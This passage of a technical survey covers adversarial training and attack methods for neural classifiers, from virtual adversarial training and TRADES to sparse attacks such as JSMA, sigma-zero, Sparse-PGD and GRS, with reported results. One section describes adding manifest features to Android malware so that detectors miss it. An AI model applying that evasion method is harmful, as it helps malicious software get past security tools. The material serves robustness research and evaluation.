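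Virtual adversarial training (VAT) works only if nearby inputs usually belong to the same class. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, show two ways it can fail, using two crescents of points, one for each class. The boundary cut across a crescent when ε was small, because VAT does not guarantee that two points more than 2ε apart get the same label. When ε was large, the region around a point reached into the other crescent, and the penalty pushed the model toward the same output for points of different classes.

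The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a prediction is correct. If the model gives a whole cluster the wrong label, smoothing preserves the mistake. The penalty is zero for a model that gives the same probabilities for every image, and the labelled loss discourages this outcome but can't always prevent it. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) trained networks with a similar penalty but did not hold the clean output constant. The networks learned to give every class equal probability on the unlabelled images, and their test accuracy stayed close to chance. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tried both versions and found no difference, so the risk of this failure seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

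### The results of 2017

Miyato and colleagues compared VAT with random perturbation training (RPT) to find out whether the direction of the perturbation matters. RPT uses the same objective but skips the power iteration, so its perturbation has length ε and a random direction. The table gives test error rates averaged over several random seeds. All results in a row use the same network. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

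| Data | Labelled images | No penalty | RPT | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | not reported | 1.58% | 1.27% |
| MNIST | 100 | not reported | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | not reported | 18.56% | 14.87% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | not reported | 8.41% | 6.83% |

VAT beat RPT in every row, by the widest margin on MNIST with only 100 labels. The rows with few labels show the benefit of choosing the perturbation's direction adversarially rather than at random. They don't show how much the unlabelled images contributed, because they have no figure for training on the labelled images alone.

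On fully labelled MNIST, the researchers also ran adversarial training with the correct labels, using a network with four hidden layers and no information about which pixels were neighbours. Adversarial training had an error of 0.79% with FGSM's L-infinity limit and 0.71% with an L2 limit. On the 10,000 test images, VAT made 15 fewer errors than the L-infinity version, and the change of norm accounts for 8 of those. Ladder networks, a specialised architecture, had already reached 0.57%.

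On a larger CIFAR-10 network, again with 4,000 labels, VAT's error was 14.18% with one power iteration and 14.25% with four. Besides the large gap between the first two eigenvalues, a likely reason the extra iterations didn't help is that training, unlike a single-step attack, can compensate for a step in the wrong direction. VAT draws a new random start each time it processes an image, so over many passes it perturbs the image in both directions along the dominant eigenvector and smooths the model on both sides.

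Penalising uncertain predictions (entropy minimisation) and adding small shifts and horizontal flips to the training images both helped VAT much more than extra iterations. On the larger network, entropy minimisation alone lowered the error from 14.18% to 13.15%, and the shifts and flips alone lowered it to 11.36%. Using both lowered it to 10.55%.

### Why random directions do worse

For small ε, RPT's average penalty, the mean of ½ rᵀHr over random vectors r of length ε, is ½ε² times the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the number of pixels. A ten-class model of MNIST digits has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, so with the same α and ε, this average is at most 9/784 of VAT's penalty, or about 1%. A larger α can make up for the difference in strength, but RPT would still penalise the sum of the eigenvalues, while VAT penalises only the largest, which measures the model's greatest sensitivity.

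Miyato and colleagues considered a second explanation, that RPT's updates might be too noisy because random perturbations differ greatly from one training step to the next. To measure the noise, they divided the standard deviation of the penalty's gradient by the length of its average. On MNIST this ratio was up to three times as large for RPT as for VAT. Averaging over nine independent perturbations cuts the noise they cause to a third, so they gave RPT nine random perturbations per update and the best value of α they found, 7. RPT's ratio was then no higher than VAT's at the start of training, but RPT still performed worse than VAT. Lower variance may help VAT, but it can't fully explain VAT's advantage.

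### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues found label leaking in networks trained on FGSM images. A label has leaked if the model correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding one made without it.

One remedy for label leaking is to replace the true label with the model's own prediction for the clean image. This changes the FGSM image only when the model misclassifies the clean image, in which case the true label would add information that the model doesn't have. The adversarially trained ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues misclassified more than a fifth of clean images, so many labels could leak. Far fewer could leak on MNIST. When Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the adversarially trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues, they found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, too few to stand out among the errors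 that the attack caused.

Kurakin and colleagues also recommended Miyato and colleagues' divergence as a remedy for label leaking. The virtual adversarial perturbation depends only on the image and the model, so it can't reveal a label that the model doesn't already predict. In Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, leaking disappeared with label-free attacks. It also disappeared with iterated attacks, probably because many steps leave a less predictable pattern.

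Leaving out the label may not prevent leaking, though. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leaking even when the adversarial images were made without true labels. It argues that training on single steps changes the gradient. For some small values of ε, the gradient at the clean image comes to point slightly against the gradient at the altered image, so a step meant to raise the loss lowers it. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe leaking on ImageNet when training used one step of 16 brightness levels, and switched to two steps of 8. If the gradient explanation is right, part of the problem comes from taking a single step, which VAT does too.

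### VAT-trained networks under stronger attacks

Training on one-step adversarial images can produce a network that resists only one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on images perturbed in one step towards the class it considered least likely. On such images at ε = 16, its accuracy was 73.9%, against 29.5% for an ordinary network. When the attack took many small steps towards the least likely class, the trained network's accuracy was 1.5% and the ordinary network's 0.7%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that single-step training has a degenerate solution, in which a straight line no longer approximates the loss near an image. The gradient is then misleading for one-step attacks, but better attacks can still find damaging perturbations. The paper's remedy is to include perturbations made on other, already trained networks in the training data.

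The 2017 experiments on VAT can't rule out this kind of false robustness. Miyato and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, one with VAT and one without, made virtual adversarial examples on each, and tested both networks on both sets. At an L2 length of about 1, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes on both sets. But it had been trained on this kind of perturbation, and if the sign of each perturbation was random, about half of them may have moved the image away from the decision boundary.

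Uesato and colleagues tested a version of VAT on CIFAR-10. They trained each network on 4,000 labelled and up to 32,000 unlabelled images, then attacked it with 20 steps of iterated FGSM at ε = 8/255. Because this attack has an L-infinity limit, their version replaced VAT's power iteration with one signed step of size ε. A nearly identical method that used ten steps of PGD in training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate under attack. On SVHN, with 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images and a smaller ε, the gap was 1.6 points.

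The one-step version beat the methods that used only the labelled images by about 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.3 on SVHN, so the unlabelled images helped even with a weak attack. This is indirect evidence about the original method, which limits perturbations by their L2 norm and uses power iteration. The original would probably do no better against an L-infinity attack than a version adapted to the L-infinity limit.

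### TRADES and a stronger inner attack

The best-known descendant of VAT's penalty in adversarial defence is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues published in 2019. As Carmon and colleagues present it, TRADES minimises

−log p_y(x) + β max KL[p(x) ‖ p(x + r)]

where the maximum covers every change r of L-infinity size at most ε, and β sets the balance between accuracy on clean images and robustness. The second term is VAT's divergence with a different limit on r. (Zhang and colleagues' paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but their code uses this one.) The original TRADES applies the penalty only to labelled images, although the divergence itself doesn't use the labels.

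The larger difference between VAT and TRADES is how they search for r. VAT takes one step along an approximate eigenvector, while TRADES runs PGD on the divergence. Following the original TRADES settings, Carmon and colleagues used ten steps of 0.007 each, with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) and β = 6. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image, so TRADES starts PGD a small random displacement away from it.

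That random start can bring back the sign problem of the virtual adversarial perturbation. Uesato and colleagues point out that if the random displacement happens to raise the probability of the predicted class, the gradient of the divergence points towards raising it further. In their training they therefore took the model's predicted class as the label, ran an ordinary PGD attack against it, and used the divergence only for the training loss. This worked better in their experiments, although Zhang and colleagues had found that a random start was enough for PGD to maximise the divergence.

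### Unlabelled images as a source of robustness

The error rate under attack is at most the ordinary error rate plus the share of images on which an attack can change the model's prediction. Only the ordinary error rate depends on labels, which is why unlabelled data might help with robustness. In 2019, the changed predictions were the larger problem. Uesato and colleagues cite a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 87% accuracy on clean images and 46% under attack.

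Carmon and colleagues collected 500,000 unlabelled images resembling those in CIFAR-10 and compared two ways of using them. The first applies the TRADES penalty directly to the unlabelled images, as VAT would, with the model's current output as the reference. The second, robust self-training, trains an ordinary network (96.0% accurate), uses it to give the new images fixed labels, and then applies TRADES to the whole collection. The researchers attacked the networks with 40 steps of PGD and five random restarts, at ε = 8/255.

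| Training | Unlabelled images | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| VAT-style penalty | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |

The VAT-style penalty gained only about one point over TRADES, while fixed labels gained seven. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robustly trained network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to provide good targets for its own training. Entropy minimisation had helped ordinary VAT, but here it lowered a smaller network's accuracy under attack from 53.6% to 15.4% at the highest weight they tried. Extra data without robust training gave no protection, as the last row shows.

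Fixed labels don't need to be very accurate. Uesato and colleagues replaced half of them with random wrong classes and lost less than ten points of accuracy under attack. Their best method combined fixed labels with the VAT divergence. With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images, it reached 54.1% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 55.5% for a network that had labels for all 36,000.

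Some of these gains shrink under stronger attacks. In a larger experiment, Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 unlabelled images to the full CIFAR-10 training set and compared the result with TRADES on the same architecture. The gain was 5.07 points under the 20-step attack but only 0.77 under an attack that targeted every wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. A much deeper network raised the gain under the stronger attack to 3.72 points.

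Carmon and colleagues also used random perturbations to defend against attacks. They trained networks with the same divergence but replaced the attack with heavy Gaussian noise, much as in RPT. The resulting classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer, which makes it possible to prove that sufficiently small changes cannot alter the result. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images raised the share of CIFAR-10 test images with guaranteed correct answers for every L-infinity change up to 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%. VAT offers no such guarantee, although it had been more accurate than RPT.

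### From small perturbations to strong augmentation

VAT remained a leading method in semi-supervised learning for a while. Oliver, Odena and colleagues tested the main methods under common conditions in 2018, and VAT was one of the best in that comparison, according to Carmon and colleagues and to Suzuki and Sato. The methods that later outperformed it changed images in ways that people would recognise as harmless, such as shifting, rotating or recolouring them.

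Shifting an image slightly can change it a lot in L2 distance. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels black and another 20 white, an L2 change of √40, or about 6.3. The best perturbation size ε for virtual adversarial training (VAT) on fully labelled MNIST was 2.0, so the VAT penalty never compares the model's predictions for these two images, although they show the same digit. Raising ε to 6.3 would also allow changes that turn one digit into another.

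Suzuki and Sato tried to keep the adversarial search without restricting it to small pixel changes. Their method, RAT, applies VAT's power iteration to the parameters of a transformation to find the shift, distortion or colour change that most alters the model's output. VAT is the special case in which the transformation adds a vector to the image. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, RAT outperformed VAT and the other methods they tested, but someone must choose transformations that preserve the class.

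FixMatch, a widely used later method, alters images without an adversarial search. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes how FixMatch makes two versions of each unlabelled image, one slightly altered and one heavily altered. If the model is confident enough in its prediction for the first, that prediction becomes the label for the second. *Multimodal Deep Generative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning under Class Imbalance* (2026) cites VAT as an example of training a model to give consistent predictions for an image and its altered version. The paper reports that most recent methods are based on this idea, and that combining several strategies has brought further improvements.

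### Where VAT is still in use

VAT remains useful where nobody has a good list of harmless transformations, since it needs only a differentiable model. *CPDA* (2026) adapts classifiers for time series, such as sensor readings, from a labeled data source to an unlabeled one. It applies the VAT penalty to both sources to limit the damage from wrong labels generated by the model.

Other work perturbs a network's internal features instead of its input. The parking-space detector in *Advancing Real-World Parking Slot Detection with Large-Scale Dataset and Semi-Supervised Baseline* (2025) trains on unlabelled images using a teacher network and a student network. An earlier method always used the teacher to compute the perturbation, but this detector uses whichever network produces the more disruptive perturbation, because the student's is sometimes better early in training.

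VAT's power iteration has also helped to train image generators. In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, one network produces images and another, the critic, scores them. The critic's scores for two images must not differ by more than the distance between the images. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, argues that random pairs of images rarely come close to the worst violation of this rule, and uses power iteration to find pairs that do. The resulting generators were competitive with the best of their kind, and Terjék shows that VAT can be derived as a special case of the method.

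Small numbers can't be added to words, so researchers instead perturb embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens (words or parts of words). One such method, TAVAT, sets the perturbation size for each token instead of applying one limit to the whole text. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses it as a baseline for a newer defence. In speech translation, *Cross-Modal Robustness Transfer (CMRT)* (2026) mixes embeddings of adversarial text into the representation of speech and trains the model to keep its output close to its output for clean input, a step the paper compares to VAT.

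*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists VAT among the ways to make such models less sensitive to changes in their input. It describes penalties of this kind as usually requiring less computation than adversarial training but sometimes being less effective against targeted attacks. VAT requires less computation only than multi-step adversarial training, since it needs about as many backward passes as training on FGSM examples.

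## Faster saliency attacks and newer sparse attacks, 2016 to 2026

FGSM changes every input feature slightly, which isn't possible with some data. An Android app either requests access to the camera or it doesn't, so an attacker can't raise that feature by 0.1. JSMA suits this kind of data better because it tries to change as few features as possible.

### Hiding Android malware behind 20 extra features

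Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, adapted JSMA to fool malware detectors. They trained their own neural networks on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. A list of 545,333 zeros and ones describes each app. A one might mean that the app requests a certain permission or contains a certain network address. The average malicious app has 62 ones.

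The attacker wants the detector to call a malicious app benign, but the app must still work. Grosse and colleagues therefore restricted the attack in three ways:

- It may add features but never remove them, because the app might need whatever it loses.
- It may add only features from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. This leaves about 234,000 features. Each takes one extra line in the file and doesn't interfere with the code.
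- It may add at most 20 features. An average malicious app would then have 82, and a quarter of malicious apps have more than 83 anyway.

At each step, the attack computes the derivative of the "benign" probability with respect to every feature. It picks the absent manifest feature with the largest positive derivative, sets it to 1 and recomputes the derivatives. Like JSMA-F, it works with probabilities, so it doesn't need the pair search, which would have taken about 27 billion comparisons per step.

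The attack's success rate is the share of malicious apps that the detector caught before the attack and missed afterwards. Across 35 networks with different layers and training mixes, the rate ranged from 35% to 84%, and the attack added between 10 and 18 features on average. For the standard design, with two hidden layers of 200 units, the rate was 63% to 78%. These rates are lower than JSMA's 97% on handwritten digits, and Grosse and colleagues attribute the difference to the constraints of the malware setting.

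Grosse and colleagues altered lists of features and don't report rebuilding an app and running it. Their detectors also analyze only an app's files. The researchers expected a detector that monitors the app as it runs to be much harder to evade.

None of the defences they tried worked well. Training on fewer features usually helped the attacker, and when the detector used only manifest features, the attack's success rate reached 99% in the worst case. Defensive distillation lowered the success rate to about 40%, but the distilled networks missed more malware even without an attack. Retraining one network with 100 adversarial samples lowered the rate from 73% to 67%, while 250 samples raised it to 79%. The main experiment had measured 63% for a network with the same layers and training mix, so these six-point changes may be noise.

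### Dropping the target class and the fixed direction

An attacker of an image classifier often accepts any wrong label, unlike a malware author, who needs a specific one. The original JSMA still requires a target class, so finding the easiest of nine targets takes nine runs. The attacker must also decide in advance whether to brighten or darken pixels.

In 2018, Wiyatno and Xu removed the need to choose a target class or a fixed direction of pixel change. Their untargeted version reverses the saliency map for the original class. It brightens pixels that lower that class's output and raise the combined output of the others, and stops as soon as the prediction changes. Their maximal version can also darken pixels. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class, picks the pair with the highest score, and brightens or darkens it accordingly. It keeps a record of past changes to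 avoid repeatedly brightening and darkening the same pixel.

The table shows the average number of features changed. The targeted and untargeted attacks only increase pixel values, and every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of images.

| Data | Outputs used | Targeted, easiest class | Untargeted | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | probabilities | 17.9 | 18.8 | 14.1 |
| MNIST | logits | 52.0 | 20.0 | 15.3 |
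| CIFAR-10 | probabilities | 15.5 | 18.6 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | logits | 42.2 | 22.6 | 25.7 |

The targeted figures overstate the original attack's performance because they use the best of nine runs, chosen afterward. With probabilities, the untargeted version changes one to three more features but needs only one run. With logits, it changes about half as many features or fewer. This is probably because it can succeed by reaching any wrong class, so it matters less that the logit map gives equal weight to classes it has no chance of reaching.

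The maximal version helped on MNIST but did slightly worse than the untargeted one on CIFAR-10. Having more options at each step doesn't guarantee fewer steps overall, because the search still picks the highest-scoring pair each time.

Wiyatno and Xu also ran the maximal attack with steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5 on the change to any feature. On CIFAR-10, the average number of changed features rose from 17.4 to 23.3, while the L2 size fell from 2.16 to 0.54. The success rate fell only slightly, to 98.4%, so an attacker who also wants a small L2 size does not need to saturate every chosen pixel.

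### Weighting each class by its probability

Combey and colleagues dealt with the equal weighting directly. Their weighted JSMA comes from the derivative of the target's log-probability:

∂ log p_t / ∂xᵢ = (1 − p_t) ∂z_t / ∂xᵢ − Σ p_j ∂z_j / ∂xᵢ, summed over every class j except t

The weighted map keeps the target's derivative aᵢ but multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's probability before summing. If aᵢ is positive and the weighted sum is negative, both terms on the right are positive, so a small increase in the pixel must raise the target's probability. The original logit map, which sums the rivals' derivatives without weighting them, does not guarantee this.

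In the earlier three-class example, the original map accepts a pixel that lowers the target's probability. The two rival classes have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.01, and brightening the pixel changes their logits at rates of 2 and −10. The weighted sum is 0.50 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, so the weighted map rejects the pixel.

The weighted map still doesn't rank pixels by their effect on the target, because it multiplies two quantities that the formula adds. Suppose the target's probability is 0.1. A pixel with a = 3 and a weighted sum of −0.1 raises the log-probability at a rate of 2.8, and one with a = 1 and a weighted sum of −1 raises it at a rate of 1.9. The map scores them 0.3 and 1, so it ranks the less effective pixel higher.

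Another variant, Taylor JSMA, accounts for how far a pixel can still move. It multiplies both the target's derivative and the weighted sum by 1 − xᵢ, the distance to full brightness. The original map treats a nearly white pixel like a black one, and Taylor JSMA overcorrects for this. A pixel at 0.9 can move a tenth as far as a black pixel with the same derivatives, but its score is a hundredth as large because the distance enters both factors.

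Combey and colleagues found both variants more than 50 times as fast as Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on CIFAR-10, although that attack was more effective overall. They recommended the Taylor version for targeted attacks and preferred the weighted version for untargeted ones, mainly because it is simpler to implement.

### FastJSMA's two gradients

The weighted versions still compare every pair of pixels. *FastJSMA*, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, describes an untargeted attack that instead uses two gradients to rank single pixels.

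Both gradients come from artificial labels. To make the label for the suppression gradient, the attack takes the model's own output f, subtracts 1 from the entry for the current class c, and adds √N to the entry for a candidate class a, where N is the number of classes. For the excitation gradient it subtracts 1 for the current class and adds 1 for every other class. If the loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label, the two gradients are

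g⁻ = ∇f_c − √N ∇f_a

g⁺ = ∇f_c − Σ ∇f_j, summed over every class j except c

Moving against either gradient lowers the current class's score. Moving against g⁻ also raises the candidate's score, while moving against g⁺ raises the scores of all the other classes together. Each gradient takes one backward pass, regardless of the number of classes. The attack divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies g⁻ by N and adds the two. It then changes the pixels with the strongest combined values and ignores those below a threshold.

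*FastJSMA* presents this as a way to avoid computing the full Jacobian, which the original saliency map doesn't need either. The original map uses only the target class's derivatives and the sum of the other classes' derivatives, which two backward passes can compute. Much of the speed-up probably comes from dropping the search over pixel pairs. The attack may also reuse one set of gradients for many pixels, since its running time rose only from 318 to 411 microseconds as the number of changed pixels went from 2 to 50.

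The attack tries the most probable wrong classes one after another as the candidate class a and stops at the first success. It tries up to about √N of them, where N is the number of classes, so the limit is 10 for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and 32 for ImageNet (1,000 classes). If they all fail, it runs once more without a candidate. On CIFAR-10, the main test allowed up to 10 attempts, although √N is about 3. In a separate test, going from one attempt to ten raised the success rate from 35.2% to 44.7%, with most of the gain in the first four attempts.

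All the attacks below changed 8 pixels (0.78%) of each CIFAR image or 196 pixels (0.39%) of each ImageNet image. The networks were ResNet-18 models without adversarial training.

| Data | Attack | Success rate | Microseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random pixels | 7.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 |
| CIFAR-10 | untargeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 |
| CIFAR-10 | weighted JSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 |
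| CIFAR-100 | random pixels | 15.31% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 |
| CIFAR-100 | untargeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| CIFAR-100 | weighted JSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| ImageNet | random pixels | 2.97% | 8 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 |

FastJSMA matched untargeted JSMA while running about 35 times as fast on CIFAR-10 and 81 times as fast on CIFAR-100. Weighted JSMA fooled the networks more often but took 25 times as long as FastJSMA on CIFAR-10 and 68 times as long on CIFAR-100. Both older attacks ran out of memory on ImageNet.

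The success rates are percentages of all test images, including those the network already misclassified. An attack apparently succeeds when it changes the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. If existing errors counted as successes, changing random pixels could hardly have a success rate of only 2.97% on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 typically misclassifies about 30% of images. Comparison with this random baseline suggests that choosing the pixels well accounts for about 36 percentage points of FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 and 30 on CIFAR-100.

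### A smooth stand-in for the L0 count

By the time FastJSMA appeared, researchers who test robustness had largely moved to attacks that optimise the whole set of changes together. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, start from the reason that gradient descent can't minimise the L0 size directly. The count jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a feature changes at all, and then stays flat. Their attack, σ-zero, replaces the count with a smooth function of the changes δᵢ:

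Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 1 contributes 0.999 to this sum, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. The function is close to the true count for large changes and falls gradually towards zero as changes get smaller.

The attack minimises this sum, divided by the number of features, plus a loss. The loss is 1 plus the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit while the model is right, and zero once it is wrong. The divided sum can't exceed 1, so a successful perturbation always has a lower total than a failed one. The attacker therefore doesn't need to search for a good weighting of size against loss, which the L-BFGS attack of 2013 required for every image.

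Starting with no change, σ-zero repeats these steps 1,000 times:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1.
2. Take a step against the gradient and clip the image to the valid range.
3. Reset to zero every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. Raise the threshold if the model is now wrong, lower it if the model is still right, and shorten the next step.
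5. Save the perturbation if it is the sparsest success so far.

The third step is essential because tiny changes add almost nothing to the smooth sum, so without a threshold the attack would change every feature a little. The threshold also lets σ-zero discard a feature it chose early on, which JSMA can't do.

One test network, which Carmon and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images, kept 62.5% accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. For half of the test images, σ-zero fooled this network by changing at most 11 of the 3,072 colour values. When σ-zero could change 50 values, the network classified less than 5% of the images correctly. Training on small changes to every pixel evidently gives little protection against large changes to a few. A network trained against attacks with a limit on the sum of absolute changes, which resembles a limit on their number, did better. σ-zero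 needed a median of 32 values to fool it, and the network still classified 27% of the images correctly when 50 values could be changed.

These figures count images that the network already misclassifies without an attack as successes with zero changes. Carmon and colleagues' network misclassifies about a tenth of the images this way.

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with 11 other sparse attacks, but not with JSMA. On the same network, the attack closest to σ-zero in perturbation size changed a median of 16 values and took 4.7 seconds per image, while σ-zero took 0.7 seconds.

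### Sparse-PGD and Sparse-AutoAttack

σ-zero looks for the smallest number of changes that works on each image. Other tests fix the number of pixels and ask how many images survive. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, designed an attack for this purpose, which splits the perturbation into two parts:

δ = p ⊙ m

Here p holds a candidate colour change for every pixel, m is a mask with a one for each pixel the attack changes and a zero for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. A changed pixel counts once, however many of its three colour values change.

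The attack updates p with signed gradient steps, as iterated FGSM does, but only the valid brightness range limits the change. The mask is harder to update, because a gradient can't move a zero gradually towards a one. Sparse-PGD therefore keeps a continuous score for every pixel, adjusts the scores by gradient ascent and puts the ones where the k highest scores are. To compute the gradient, it replaces this selection step with a smooth function of the scores. Small changes in the scores often leave the mask unchanged, so if the mask stays the same for three iterations while the attack is still failing, Sparse-PGD draws new random scores.

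The update to p has two versions. One changes the colours of only the currently selected pixels, which refines the current perturbation. The other updates all pixels, so that those entering the mask later already have useful colours. Zhong and Liu found that the two versions complement each other. They combined both with Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients, to form Sparse-AutoAttack. As with AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack in the set fails on it.

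### Letting the gradient propose and the loss decide

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) tries to save the time of running several attacks by replacing them with one. Sparse-PGD accepts every gradient step, even though the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a full pixel change. Sparse-RS keeps only changes that improve the loss, but it chooses pixels without using the gradient. The new attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to choose which changes to try and, like Sparse-RS, keeps only those that improve the loss.

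GRS begins with k random pixels in random colours, then repeatedly does the following:

1. It draws new pixels to add, favouring those with a large predicted benefit but leaving a good deal to chance.
2. It draws the same number of current pixels to drop, favouring more strongly those that seem to contribute little.
3. It sets each colour of a new pixel to 0 or 1, according to the sign of the gradient.
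4. It runs the network and keeps the swap only if the loss has improved. If not, it leaves those pixels out of its next proposals until some swap succeeds.

The attack swaps most of the pixels at a time at first and only one or two near the end.

The amounts of randomness differ because the two rankings are not equally reliable. On four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was only 0.06 to 0.12 for pixels to add, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for pixels to remove. JSMA only adds pixels, so it relies on the less reliable ranking.

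The gradient's sign, the basis of FGSM, also helps in choosing a pixel's new colour. Setting each of the pixel's three colour channels to 0 or 1 gives eight possible combinations. On nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the combination given by the signs matched the most damaging combination in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The table shows the percentage of images still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD column gives the better result from the attack's two versions. The attacks could change 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 50 on ImageNet.

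| Network | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | σ-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet trained against L-infinity attacks | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet trained against L2 attacks | 15.4 | 18.2 | 13.7 | 35.4 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet trained on Sparse-PGD images | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 78.4 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, the same with a TRADES loss | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 58.0 |
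| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained against L-infinity attacks | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| ImageNet, XCiT trained against L-infinity attacks | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 26.4 |

Across the 18 main settings, GRS was significantly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack on eight and significantly weaker on one, with no significant difference on the other nine. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran about four to five times as fast as the three attacks in Sparse-AutoAttack. Each approach also fooled the networks on images that the other missed, so even the lowest robustness figures overstate how robust these networks are.

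The two networks trained on Sparse-PGD images show why a robustness test needs attacks other than the one used in training. They keep 75% and 80.5% accuracy under Sparse-PGD alone, but a random search without gradients lowers this to 35.2% and 61.4%. Training had made the gradient misleading, so that on both networks the predicted effect of adding a pixel correlated negatively with the true effect.

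σ-zero does far worse here than in its own paper, where it beat Sparse-PGD in 17 of 18 comparisons. The unit of counting may explain much of this. Cinà and colleagues limited the number of colour values, while this test limits the number of pixels. An attack that saves colour values may scatter them over many pixels and run out of its allowance sooner. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, σ-zero was nearly as strong as GRS.

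### How JSMA would compare

The tests of σ-zero and GRS don't include JSMA, and *FastJSMA* doesn't include any of the newer attacks. The closest they come to a common test is an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet, which both FastJSMA and σ-zero attacked. FastJSMA changed the prediction on 54.89% of images with 196 pixels, while σ-zero left only 0.3% of images correctly classified with at most 100 colour values. σ-zero's result includes images the network misclassified without an attack, but the gap is too large for those errors to explain. FastJSMA took 0.008 seconds per image on a less powerful graphics processor, compared with 0.06 for σ-zero.

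On undefended CIFAR-10 networks, GRS left 6.0% of images correctly classified after changing five pixels and 0.1% after changing ten. Weighted JSMA changed only about half of the predictions with eight pixels. The networks differed, and FastJSMA's "pixels" may be single colour values, since the average L2 size of its perturbations is about what eight such values would give. GRS can change three values per pixel and takes up to 10,000 steps. Even so, JSMA and its variants look too weak for a serious test of robustness.

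The saliency map is also used to evaluate other attacks. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) built an attack that changes connected patches of an image instead of scattered pixels. To judge whether a patch covers something that matters to the network, they calculate how much of the perturbation's L2 norm falls on pixels that JSMA's map rates highly. This score may be less reliable when the attack changes pixels a lot, because the map describes the effect of very small changes.

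### Why one-step training fails against sparse attacks

Training on Sparse-PGD images partly protects a network, but the original method takes 20 attack steps for every training update. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. On CIFAR-10 with 20 changed pixels, accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to zero, or from 61.7% to 31.0% with a TRADES loss.

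The collapse to zero is an example of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the weak attack used in training. One such network correctly classified 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images altered by the one-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues had also seen higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones with FGSM, and called it label leaking.

With an L-infinity or L2 limit, this failure comes from steps of the wrong size, and several known remedies adjust the size. Zhong and colleagues tested whether that also holds for sparse attacks by shrinking the one-step perturbations to between 10% and 80% of full strength. The network's accuracy never fell below 69%, although Sparse-AutoAttack could fool it on every image. They concluded that the one-step attack picks the wrong pixels, so adjusting how much those pixels change can't help much.

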